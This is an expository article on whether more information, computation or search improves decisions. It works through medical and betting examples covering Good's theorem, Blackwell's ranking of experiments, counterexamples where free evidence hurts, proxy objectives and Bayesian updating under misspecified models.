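# Does more information processing improve decisions when the model or the objective may be wrong?

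## What is the difference between reducing uncertainty and making a better decision?

Decision theory studies choice when the outcome depends on facts that the chooser does not know. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how uncertain someone is and how much a message reduces that uncertainty. Both fields use probabilities, but the amount by which information reduces uncertainty is a separate quantity from the amount by which it improves a choice. The two are measured in different units, and although knowing more often leads to a better choice, one quantity can be large while the other is zero.

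Economists and statisticians call the amount by which information improves a decision the value of information. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces its formal study back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. Dennis Lindley then used Shannon's measure of information to rate how informative an experiment is, and Morris DeGroot generalised that measure to any kind of loss. The best-known result in the field is that free information never lowers expected utility. Its proof assumes that the decision maker's model contains the truth and that the quantity she maximises is the one that matters. When either assumption fails, it is much less clear what more data, more computing or a wider search achieve.

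### States, acts and expected utility

The standard vocabulary comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is one way the world might be. An act is something the person deciding can do, and each act has a consequence in each state. Utility is a number for how much the person wants a consequence. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across states, weighted by each state's probability, and the theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. Savage's probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief, and two reasonable people may hold different ones.

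A doctor's patient has condition X with probability 0.7 or condition Y with probability 0.3. Treatment 1 is worth 10 if the patient has X and 0 if the patient has Y. Treatment 2 is worth 4 if the patient has X and 8 if the patient has Y. The expected utility of treatment 1 is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and that of treatment 2 is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2. So the doctor gives treatment 1, knowing there is a 30% chance it will do nothing.

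### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities and measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. The doctor's uncertainty between X and Y is 0.88 bits, slightly less than the fair coin's because she already leans towards X.

Now suppose she can order a test that gives the right answer four times in five, whichever condition the patient has. Of every 100 such patients, 62 get an X result (56 correctly) and 38 get a Y result (24 correctly). The probability of X rises from 0.70 to 0.90 after an X result and falls to 0.37 after a Y result.

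Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a new distribution p and an old one q it is Σ p log₂(p/q), which is zero when the two agree. An X result moves the doctor's beliefs by 0.17 bits on this measure, and a Y result, the more surprising of the two, moves them by 0.34. (It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping p and q generally changes the answer.)

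Mutual information is how much one thing, here the test result, reveals on average about another, here the condition. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) presents two ways to compute it. One is to average the KL divergences, weighting each by how often its result occurs. The other is to subtract the average entropy after the test from the entropy before it, here 0.881 − 0.645. Both give 0.24 bits. The test reduces uncertainty only on average, and a Y result increases the doctor's entropy from 0.88 to 0.95 bits.

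### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the rise in expected utility from learning something before choosing. If the doctor could find out which condition the patient has, she would give treatment 1 for X and treatment 2 for Y, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Without that knowledge, the highest expected utility she can reach is 7, so the 0.88 bits of information are worth 2.4.

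The imperfect test works the same way. Treatment 1 is the better choice when the probability of X is above 4/7, or about 0.57. An X result leaves the probability well above that threshold, so the doctor keeps her original choice. A Y result lowers it below the threshold, so she switches treatments. The expected utility of following the test is 8.08, which makes the test worth 1.08. All of that gain comes from the Y results, even though they leave her less certain than before, because the X results make her more confident without changing her choice.

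Suppose a weaker test were right only three times in five. A Y result would lower the probability of X to 0.61, which is still above the 4/7 threshold, so the doctor would give treatment 1 whatever the result. The test would provide about 0.02 bits of information but have no value.

Even a large reduction in uncertainty can fail to improve a decision. Suppose an infection has eight equally likely strains, and all eight respond alike to every available treatment. Learning which strain is present removes 3 bits of uncertainty, more than three times what separates X from Y, but doesn't help choose a treatment. *Revelation Control* (2026) gives the general condition: finer information has value exactly when no rule that uses only the coarser information is already optimal. Finer information can therefore improve prediction without improving the choice among available actions, while the best choice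 may depend on only a very small part of a very complicated state.

Tuisov shows that bits can be a poor guide even if we exclude irrelevant facts such as the strain and count only bits about which act is best. Suppose the doctor must also pick one of two wound dressings, each equally likely to be the better one, and the better one is better by 0.01. Finding out which it is removes a full bit of uncertainty about the best act, but is worth only 0.005, since a guess would be right half the time. As the dressings become more alike, the value of finding out shrinks towards zero, though it still removes a full bit. More generally, Tuisov shows that a procedure which always picks the most informative computation can obtain an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value.

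| What the doctor learns | Entropy removed on average (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient has X or Y, for certain | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| The result of a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| The result of a test that is right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 0 |
| Which of two nearly equal dressings is better | 1 | 0.005 |
| Which of eight strains is present, when all respond alike | 3 | 0 |

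Tuisov proves that information still limits value when losses are bounded, because a computation that yields very little information about what the loss depends on cannot be worth very much. In one task, the two are equal. Suppose the doctor has no treatment to choose and must only state a probability for each condition, and her penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the condition the patient turns out to have. Her lowest expected penalty is then the entropy, so the value of any test is exactly its mutual information with the condition.

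Entropy measures what a particular kind of forecaster loses by being uncertain. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reports a more general result, which Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica proved in 2019. For any measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty and concave, so that information lowers it on average, there is some decision problem in which it equals the loss from not knowing. In the treatment problem, this loss is greatest when the probability of X is 4/7, where the two treatments tie and knowing the condition would be worth about 3.4, whereas entropy is greatest at one half. To judge how much she needs to know the condition, the doctor should use the measure for her own problem, which she can construct only after writing down her acts and utilities.

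*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses a function that gives the highest expected utility available from any act at each belief. This function is convex. Information produces a spread of possible later beliefs whose average is the present belief, so the function's average value over those later beliefs is at least its value at the present one. Unlike entropy, the function depends on the utilities and the available acts.

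### Three ways to process more information

"More information processing" can mean gathering more data, computing more on the same data, or searching more candidate actions. The doctor gathers more data when she orders the test.

A doctor processes information she already has when she works out what a test result in the file implies. If the test is right four times in five, a Y result means a 63% chance of Y, not the 80% many people would infer, because X was more common to begin with. Savage's theory has no natural place for this step, since his ideal person has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows. Tuisov includes it by treating the output of a calculation as if it were an observation. It changes beliefs, takes time or other resources to obtain, and matters only through its effect on the final decision. The reasoner should therefore stop once no further calculation,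 including any later ones it might lead to, is expected to improve the decision enough to justify the resources it would use.

Searching for new actions can improve a decision without reducing uncertainty. If the doctor finds a third treatment that is worth 7.5 under either condition, her best expected utility rises from 7 to 7.5 while her entropy stays at 0.88 bits. The discovery also makes the other kinds of processing less useful. Perfect knowledge of the condition would still bring her to 9.4, so its value drops from 2.4 to 1.9. A new action can also make information more valuable. For example, the strain test is worthless now, but it could become useful if she found a drug that works on only one of the eight strains.

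When the model or the objective may be wrong, it helps to distinguish between gathering new data, computing on old data, and searching among candidates. New data can contradict the model. Computing on old data works out what the data and the model together imply, whether or not that is true. A search is only as good as the scores used to rank the candidates.

### When the model or the objective is wrong

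The doctor's calculations so far assume that there are two conditions, that the patient has exactly one of them, and that the table of utilities is correct. If she doubts whether the probability of X is 0.7, or whether the test is right 80% or 75% of the time, she faces parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form she accepts. Data from more patients and more test results will usually reduce it.

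Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which causes, states or relations exist. The patient may have a third condition that is not on the doctor's list, or X and Y may occur together. Treatment 1 may have looked good in past cases only because healthier patients tended to receive it. Statisticians call a model, or a set of models, misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the data. The doctor cannot detect this from entropy, because she computes it over her own list. Test results could make her completely certain that the patient has X when the patient has neither X nor Y.

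This distinction goes back to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight, an economist, used "risk" only for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, as insurers do with fires. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that there are too few similar cases to estimate a frequency. He separated the two to explain profit. A firm can insure against a measurable risk and count the premium as a cost, so Knight reasoned that profit must be the reward for bearing uncertainty that nobody can insure against.

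Knight's distinction and the modern one do not quite match. A person can be unsure which of several models is right and still put a probability on each, which is a fairly manageable kind of structural uncertainty. In Savage's theory, Knight's distinction more or less disappears, because anyone with consistent preferences behaves as though she had a probability for every event, however unusual. But consistent preferences do not guarantee that those probabilities are trustworthy.

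The objective can be wrong too. The true objective is the outcome the decision maker wants, and a proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that she maximises instead. Suppose the utilities in the doctor's table are really patient satisfaction scores, but she wants her patients to be healthy. For X patients, the score and the health value are the same. For Y patients, treatment 2 is pleasant and nearly useless, with a score of 8 and a health value of 1, while treatment 1 is unpleasant and mildly effective, with a score of 0 and a health value of 3. Without any test she gives everyone treatment 1, and the average health value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9. With free, perfect knowledge of each patient's condition, she correctly maximises the score by switching the Y patients to treatment 2. The average score rises from 7 to 9.4, but the average health value falls to 7.3.

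The example is contrived, and with other numbers the extra knowledge would have raised both averages. How often real cases resemble it is an empirical question. The example can be extended by having the doctor try harder and harder to raise the score. The usual measures of this optimisation effort are the number of candidates searched and the KL divergence between her final policy and her initial one.

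### Savage's position and the case against relying on scale

Savage argued that information cannot hurt a decision maker who is free to ignore it. In his example, a shopper can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes without knowing whether they are poor, fair or excellent. Given what she knows, her best choice is to buy one pound, which is worth 1 unit of utility. Before buying, she can get evidence by tasting a few grapes or asking another customer, with five possible outcomes. A plan assigns one of the four quantities to each outcome, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. The best plan is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the evidence improves. It is worth about 1.26, so the evidence is worth 0.26. Seeing the quality directly would be worth 1. Four of the 1,024 plans prescribe the same quantity whatever the evidence, so the shopper can still make any choice she could have made without it. For Savage,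 this is how the theory expresses the commonplace that "knowledge is not disadvantageous". I. J. Good later turned the point into a theorem.

Savage considered apparent exceptions, such as a sick person who may prefer not to learn that death is near because the knowledge would spoil the time left. He was inclined to count this as a hidden drawback of the information, and he thought that such a person might be entirely rational, though he admitted that the interpretation could seem forced. He did not need to consider a mistaken model or objective, because his argument uses the shopper's own probabilities and utilities to calculate the gain she expects before she looks.

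In *Photons = Tokens*, a paper on the economics of artificial intelligence, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) treat the token, the fragment of a word that a language model reads or produces, as a physical product that requires energy. From a high projection of the electricity that American AI systems will use in 2028, they estimate that those systems could answer about 2,200 short questions per day for every person in the world. They argue that this abundance would still leave most of the difficulty of acting well unsolved.

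One of their reasons is that entropy measures the amount of information regardless of what it is about. Ten bits about tomorrow's weather and ten bits about which treatment will prolong a patient's life are equal in amount, but only the second helps in choosing a treatment. An agent needs to know what would change if she acted differently, and in their view, learning which words tend to follow which does not by itself give a system that causal knowledge.

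They also argue that scale does not remove structural uncertainty. Maximising expected value is right when the probabilities are known, but when the model is unknown or the world is shifting, optimising within a fixed distribution can be what they call "precisely wrong". A faster system then only reaches the limits of its training sooner. They recommend experimenting and favouring actions that keep later options open, since flexibility is worth more when the current model is more likely to be mistaken. More data does not necessarily produce agreement either, because two reasoners who start from different assumptions can process the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

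The remaining reason Litowitz and colleagues give concerns the objective. Optimising a proxy produces some real improvement and some that appears only in the measurement. In their simple model, the ratio between the two depends only on the quality of the proxy, so more computing increases the total without changing the ratio. Somebody has to notice that the proxy no longer tracks the objective, and they hold that this judgement cannot be automated.

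Savage could accept the first of these reasons, including the weather and treatment examples, because the value of information is meant to distinguish bits that improve a decision from bits that don't. The dispute is about models and objectives, where Litowitz and colleagues offer arguments, illustrations and a toy model, but no trial of their own.

A follower of Savage could reply that if the doctor fears her list of conditions is incomplete, she can add "some other disease" to it and give it a probability of, say, 0.05. Structural uncertainty then becomes ordinary uncertainty, and the argument about free information still applies. But the new column is difficult to fill in, because the doctor has to say what treatment 1 is worth against a disease that nobody has described, and how often the test would report X in a patient who has it. Savage's argument mostly holds if she can make reasonable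 guesses, but otherwise it is hard to see why she should let the numbers she enters guide her.

No such repair is available for the objective. Savage's theory defines utility as what the person wants, so it cannot represent her as maximising the wrong thing. The doctor with the satisfaction scores was maximising something other than what she wanted, and it was available to her because somebody could measure it.

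## When is free information guaranteed to help?

In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved Savage's claim that information cannot hurt someone who can ignore it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should make new observations. Good answered that people who maximise expected utility expect to do at least as well by making a free observation before they choose. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this idea on two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

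### Good's proof

The doctor's two treatments and her 80% test show how the proof works. She first calculates the expected utility of each treatment after each test result. After an X result, for instance, the probability of X is 0.903, so treatment 1 has an expected utility of 9.03.

| | After an X result (62%) | After a Y result (38%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 9.03 | 3.68 | 7.00 |
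| Treatment 2 | 4.39 | 6.53 | 5.20 |
| The better treatment for each result | 9.03 | 6.53 | 8.08 |

Without the test, she can expect at most 7, the larger of the two averages. With it, she can pick the better entry in each column and expect the average of those entries, 8.08.

To show that this holds for any numbers, let p be the probability of signal 1. Act A has expected utility a₁ after signal 1 and a₂ after signal 2, and act B has b₁ and b₂.

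1. An act's expected utility now is the average of its expected utilities after the two signals. Choosing now is therefore worth the larger of pa₁ + (1 − p)a₂ and pb₁ + (1 − p)b₂.
2. Choosing after the signal is worth p × max(a₁, b₁) + (1 − p) × max(a₂, b₂), since she will take whichever act is then better.
3. max(a₁, b₁) is at least a₁, and max(a₂, b₂) is at least a₂. So choosing after the signal is worth at least as much as choosing A now. The same reasoning works for B.
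4. Choosing after the signal is therefore worth at least as much as the better of A and B now.

Choosing the best act after each signal gives an average payoff at least as high as that of the best single act chosen in advance. If both signals are possible, the two averages are equal only when one act is at least as good as the other after either signal. The same argument holds with more acts and signals.

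The guarantee applies to what the doctor expects before she sees the result. A patient with X can still get a Y result and the wrong treatment. The doctor calculates her expectation from her own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose she believes the test is right 80% of the time when it is no better than a coin toss. She will still calculate a value of 8.08 for following it, but her patients will average 6.1, less than the 7 they would have averaged without any test. Good's proof doesn't rule this out because it doesn't use the true probabilities.

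### Blackwell's ranking of experiments

Good compared having an experiment with having none. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell had already asked when one experiment is better than another. Suppose a clerk passes on the result of the doctor's 80% test but reverses it at random one time in three, whichever condition the patient has. The clerk's report is right 60% of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3), so it is as good as the weaker test from the previous section. A doctor who has the 80% test never needs the 60% one, because she could produce equivalent results by rolling a die and reversing the 80% test's result on a 1 or 2.

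Blackwell proved that an experiment E is at least as valuable as an experiment F to every decision maker, whatever her prior probabilities, acts and utilities, exactly when F can be reproduced by adding noise to the results of E. The noise may depend on the result but not on the true state. If such noise exists, anyone who has E can add it and then act as she would have acted on F, so E is worth at least as much. The converse is harder to prove: if no such noise turns E into F, then F is worth more in some decision problem. Good's theorem is a special case, because having no experiment is equivalent to having one whose results are too noisy to reveal anything.

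Blackwell's theorem also shows that often neither of two experiments is more informative in general. Suppose test C gives an X result to every patient with X and to half of those with Y, so that a Y result proves Y. Test D gives a Y result to every patient with Y and to half of those with X, so that an X result proves X. Neither test is a noisy version of the other. In the doctor's treatment problem, C is worth 1.2 and D only 0.3. But suppose a surgeon is considering an operation that is worth 1 if the patient has X and −20 if the patient has Y, while not operating is worth 0. She needs to be nearly sure of X before she operates, so D is worth 0.35 to her and C is worth nothing.

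### What the guarantee requires

Good's proof works only if the doctor maximises expected utility, both now and after she learns the result. She must also update by conditionalisation, which means her new probability for X is her old probability for X given the result. And she must be certain in advance that she will do both.

The remaining conditions concern the test itself. Taking it must not change the actual state, what the treatments do, or how much she values each outcome. It must also take negligible money and time, and not make her miss any significant opportunity. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

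### Hidden costs

In most everyday examples of unwelcome knowledge, the information changes the person's utilities. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, but a plot summary would tell her who the villain is, and she would then prefer the biography. So she does better to choose without the summary.

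The standard defence is that the summary isn't free, because it spoils the novel and the decision maker should count the lost suspense against it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, take this view of plot spoilers and surprise parties, as Savage did of the sick person who would rather not know that death is near. The reply is convincing here because the loss is easy to identify, and the decision maker would suffer it even if she ignored the summary when choosing. But if defenders said of every exception that the information wasn't really free, the theorem would be true by definition and couldn't help anyone decide whether to look.

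Schwarz thinks the example also reveals a technical problem with Good's proof. Someone who reads the summary learns who the villain is and also learns that she knows it, and this second fact ruins the book. The proof leaves it out because it assumes that she conditionalises only on the answer to the question she asked. Schwarz argues that in realistic cases people always learn more than that answer.

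### When looking changes the situation

A more serious group of exceptions arises when act–state independence fails. This is the requirement that the decision maker's actions do not affect the facts that determine whether an act succeeds. Games between people routinely violate it, because the other players respond.

Wheeler discusses an example from the economist Martin Osborne in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. Ann chooses Top or Bottom, and Ben chooses Left, Middle or Right. There are two equally likely states. Each cell below gives Ann's payoff, then Ben's. Osborne leaves some payoffs variable, and the values here are the ones most favourable to an informed Ben.

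| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

When neither player knows the state, Left is Ben's best choice whatever Ann does. Left gives him 2 against Bottom, while Middle and Right each give him 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. Against Top, Left gives him 1 and the others average 0.75. Ann can work this out, so she plays Bottom, and both get 2.

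Now suppose Ben learns the state and Ann knows that he has. Ben always has a better choice than Left, which is Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, so Ann expects him never to play Left. She therefore plays Top, which gives her 1, while Bottom would give her nothing. Ben gets 1.5, or less with the other payoffs that Osborne allows, and is worse off than if he had not learned the state.

Ben is worse off because Ann knows he is informed. If he learned the state secretly, Ann would still play Bottom and he would get 3. Promising to ignore what he knows wouldn't help, because Left is no longer in his interest once he knows the state, so Ann has no reason to believe him. Wheeler connects the game to George Akerlof's study of used cars, in which buyers stay out of the market because they know that dealers are better informed. Dealers can respond by offering warranties, but in principle it would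 also help if dealers knew as little as their customers.

Osborne's own reply is that this happens only in games, since a person deciding alone can ignore whatever she learns. In Good's terms, Ann's move is part of the state, which changes when Ben becomes informed. This reply preserves the theorem but excludes many negotiations and markets from its scope.

Schwarz gives a case with only one person choosing and a reliable predictor. The chooser will take either a black box or a white one, and she may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If the predictor expected her to look, he put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If he expected her not to look, he put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. She thinks the two predictions equally likely, so by her present estimate the white box is worth $1 on average and the black box 50 cents. If she doesn't look,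 she will take the white box. If she does look, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw it, and she will take the black box. Looking cannot change what is in the boxes, so she should not look, even though the weather has nothing to do with her choice.

Schwarz's reasoning here uses causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Its rival, evidential decision theory, judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen it. Skyrms had argued that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory but fails in evidential decision theory. His example is Newcomb's problem, in which a chooser can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the chooser would take it alone. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box, but they would refuse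 a free look inside it first. After looking, they would take the $1,000 as well whatever they saw, so agreeing to look is a sign that the opaque box is empty.

Schwarz's rain example suggests that causal decision theory doesn't escape the problem. A defender can answer that looking tells the chooser both what the weather is and that she looked. Before looking, she gives a 50% probability to having been predicted to look, but she knows that after looking she will be nearly certain of it. She therefore expects this probability to rise, which cannot happen in Good's setting, where a person's present probability is always the average of the ones she expects to have later.

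### When later beliefs cannot be trusted

Skyrms showed that this averaging property matters more than conditionalisation. The theorem still holds if the decision maker treats her later beliefs as an improvement on her present ones, so that if she learned now that she would later give X a probability of 0.9, she would give it 0.9 now. Ulysses fails this condition. He expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but he doesn't treat this as evidence that they are. He sensibly arranges not to hear the song, and not to be able to act on it if he does.

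A milder kind of self-doubt can have the same effect. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that people who are unsure whether they will update by conditionalisation can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose the doctor thinks she might read the test result backwards without noticing. If she puts the chance of this above about 27%, she expects her patients to do better without the test. She could instead treat the misreading as noise, just like the clerk's, and trust the result less or, at worst, ignore it. But this works only if she remembers to make the correction after reading the result, which is the kind of thing she doubts she will do.

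In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow object to a different part of Good's proof, the assumption that an observation gives exactly one of several answers, no two of which could both be true. They describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance is accurate only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it is at 52, she learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These two answers overlap, so both could be true.

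Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. Without looking, she thinks odd and even are equally likely, so she buys neither bet. If she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so she bets on even and loses. Wherever the hand is, looking leads her to favour the wrong answer and lose 60 cents. She knows this beforehand, so she should refuse to look.

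A natural objection is that if she knew her evidence was exactly "51, 52 or 53", she could infer that the hand was at 52, the only position that produces it. Ahmed and Salow answer that she may have this evidence without knowing precisely what it is, since a glance can hardly tell her the exact position. They add that people can act rationally on beliefs they cannot list, as animals do. Another objection is that people who glance at a clock put most of their confidence in the middle of the range. Ahmed and Salow accept that this can remove the problem, because their example needs the observer to give each neighbouring position a probability above one quarter.

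The clock example is a weak reason to avoid evidence in practice, because it depends on a disputed account of perception and on bets priced to exploit it. Ahmed and Salow mainly want to show that "look before you leap, if looking is free" is less obvious than it sounds. Their example does show this, because it makes Good's theorem depend on whether people can always tell what they have learned.

### Ranges of probability

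Many philosophers and statisticians think that a rational person need not have a single probability for every event. If she knows very little, she may have only a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. Ranges create a problem known as dilation, in which evidence widens the range for some event whatever the evidence turns out to be.

Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns, each holding ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. Before learning which urn was chosen, the decision-maker knows that the probability of black is exactly one half, because any excess of black in one urn is matched by a shortage in the other. But if she learns that the marble came from urn X, the probability of black could be anything from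 0 to 1, because she doesn't know what urn X contains. The same is true if she learns that it came from urn Y.

Now suppose she can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Before she learns which urn it is, the bet has an expected utility of 1, and she accepts. Afterwards, its expected utility is anywhere between −1 and 3. If she follows gamma-maximin, a well-known rule for such cases, she chooses the act with the best worst-case expected utility, so she refuses the bet and gets 0. If she foresees this, she will pay anything less than 1 not to find out which urn it is. In a similar example that Wheeler takes from Teddy Seidenfeld, learning how a coin landed leads someone who follows this rule to accept a certain loss of 50 cents instead of a bet she had previously considered fair.

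Wheeler concludes that knowledge can be a disadvantage for people with imprecise probabilities. Bradley and Steele attribute the problem more to the decision rule. They consider a more permissive rule, which lets a person choose any act unless another act has a higher expected utility under every probability in her range. They prove that this rule can permit her to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires her to. They recommend such rules over gamma-maximin, and they note that earlier work shows no rule for imprecise probabilities can do better in this respect.

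A defender of Good can say that the trouble comes from refusing to settle on a probability. Someone who considers every division of the marbles as likely as its mirror image will still give black a probability of one half after learning which urn it is. She still takes the bet, so the information neither helps nor harms her. Believers in imprecise probabilities would answer that her one half no longer reflects anything she knows. That is a fair answer, but they give up a guarantee in order to represent ignorance more honestly.

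Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found another exception, which applies to people with precise probabilities. Their *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) discusses paying to avoid evidence when probabilities are imprecise, but *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) had already shown that this can also happen when probabilities are finitely but not countably additive. Under such probabilities, an infinite list of possibilities can have a total probability of 1 even though each has a probability of 0. In a simple case, a person gives a hypothesis a probability of one half. If it is true, a machine picks a positive whole number by counting coin tosses until the first head. If it is false, the machine picks from all the positive whole numbers, each with a probability of 0. Every number has a positive probability if the hypothesis is true and zero probability if it is false, so whichever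 number she sees, she will become certain that the hypothesis is true. She knows this in advance, so if she holds a bet against the hypothesis, she would pay not to see the number.

Skyrms excludes such cases by requiring countable additivity. Without it, a bettor can accept an infinite series of bets that she considers fair and still be certain to lose overall. This is a reasonable defence of the requirement, and such cases cannot arise when there are only finitely many possible observations.

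### Preferences that depart from expected utility

Ahmed and Salow also consider people who dislike risk in a way that violates expected-utility theory. Their example is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. In the first choice, a person can take either $5 million if the number is between 2 and 11, or $1 million if it is between 1 and 11. Most people choose the chance at $5 million. The second choice adds $1 million to both options if the number is above 11. The second option then pays $1 million for certain, and most people take it. But the addition is the same for both options, so under expected-utility theory it is no reason to switch.

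Suppose that, before each choice, she can learn for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, both options in that choice pay the same. If it isn't, the two choices become identical, each between a chance at $5 million and a certain $1 million. Whichever option she then prefers will conflict with her original preference in one of the two choices, and in that choice she would rather not know.

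Defenders of expected utility reply that this shows her preferences are flawed, since someone could charge her a dollar to keep the answer from her. Sceptics answer that no such person exists, or that the certain million was not really available to her once she had agreed to learn the answer. Ahmed and Salow do not settle the dispute.

They propose a weaker principle that still holds in their examples: a rational person will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can freely do so. She can do this without learning the answer herself. For instance, she could program a computer to place one bet if the hand of the clock is at an odd number and another if it is at an even number. The principle is almost trivial, because she could also program the computer to place the same bet in every case.

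This is close to Savage's argument about the grapes, in which the shopper chose among complete plans, but a plan is useful only if the person can keep to it. The bettor with the urns would lose nothing by learning which urn it is if she could bind herself to bet on black either way. Ben could get his 2 if he could visibly commit to Left. Savage was right that a person who is free to ignore information cannot expect to lose by having it, but in several of these cases the person isn't free to ignore it.

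### When thinking has a cost

So far the information has come from outside, but a person can also learn by working out what follows from what she already knows. Savage saw the difficulty of assuming that she has already done this. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, he imagines a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π and who, to comply with the theory, must calculate the digit even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

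In later work, Good described "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought alone. For example, the probability a chess player assigns to winning from a given position can rise as she analyses it, although she has seen nothing new on the board. Good also distinguished ordinary rationality from "type II rationality", which takes into account the time and effort spent thinking when maximising expected utility. A quick, rough answer may therefore be rational in the type II sense.

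Skyrms shows that Good's theorem also covers thinking, if the thinking is free and unbiased. The thinker must be uncertain where her reasoning will lead, and her present estimate of each act's value must equal the average of the estimates she might reach. She cannot choose a line of thought because she expects it to make a favourite option look better. Even then, she cannot apply the theorem one step at a time, because if she could always postpone the decision for another free thought, she would never act. Skyrms concludes that she has to judge a whole strategy of deliberation, including the chance that it never ends. A time limit is one way to make sure it ends.

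Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Do the Right Thing* (1991) defines the value of a computation as how much better the act chosen after it is expected to be than the act that now looks best, minus the loss from the delay. A computation is therefore worth running only if it might change which act is chosen.

Suppose the doctor could spend an hour working through a patient's records. She now rates treatment 1 at 7 and treatment 2 at 5.2. She thinks the work has a 20% chance of raising her estimate for treatment 2 to 9 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 4.25, which averages to her present 5.2. If the estimate rises, she will switch to treatment 2 and gain 2 over treatment 1, so the work is worth 0.4 before she subtracts the harm from the delay. A calculation that could only move her estimate for treatment 1 to 6 or 8 isn't worth even a minute, since she would choose treatment 1 either way.

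Applying the rule to one computation at a time can make a reasoner stop too early. For example, two calculations might each be equally likely to raise or lower the estimate for treatment 2 by 1.2. Neither alone could raise it above 7, so each appears worthless. Together they have one chance in four of raising it to 7.6, so the pair is worth 0.15. To catch every such case, a reasoner would have to examine combinations of computations before running any of them, which also takes time.

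## What happens when the true model is not among those considered?

According to Good's theorem, a person judging by her own probabilities will expect free information to help. More data will generally correct inaccurate probabilities if the truth is among the possibilities she considers, but if it isn't, more data can make her choices steadily worse.

An official knows from long records that her current policy succeeds 55% of the time. She could replace it with a new policy that she believes succeeds either 40% or 90% of the time, with equal odds. Its true success rate is 60%. Before she has any data, she expects the new policy to succeed 65% of the time, so she adopts it, which is the right choice although her reasons are wrong.

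Now suppose she can observe the results of the new policy for free. A success is 9/4 times as likely if the rate is 90%, and a failure is six times as likely if the rate is 40%. Each success therefore moves the natural log of the odds by 0.81 towards 90%, and each failure moves it by 1.79 towards 40%. Six cases in ten succeed, so the average shift per case is 0.4 × 1.79 − 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.23 towards 40%. After 20 cases, typically 12 successes and 8 failures, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of 40%. She goes back to the old policy, and the success rate falls from 60% to 55%.

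She had expected perfect information about the new policy to raise her average from 0.65 to 0.725, a gain of 0.075, because she would use the old policy if the new one's rate was 40% and the new one if it was 90%. Instead, the information led to a loss of 0.05. Collecting more of it makes her more likely to go back to the old policy by mistake, with a 75% chance that she has done so after 20 cases and a 96% chance after 100.

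### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, a person who updates by Bayes's rule ends up believing only in a particular set of candidate values. The set contains only the true value if her model is correct, but if the model is wrong, it may contain several values, and her beliefs may keep shifting among them. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk noted that these values are the ones with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. When there is only one, her beliefs converge to it.

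In the official's case, the KL divergence from the truth, in natural logarithms, is 0.08 for the 40% candidate and 0.31 for the 90% candidate. Each new case shifts her log-odds toward the nearer candidate by the difference, 0.23, on average, so the total shift grows in proportion to the number of cases.

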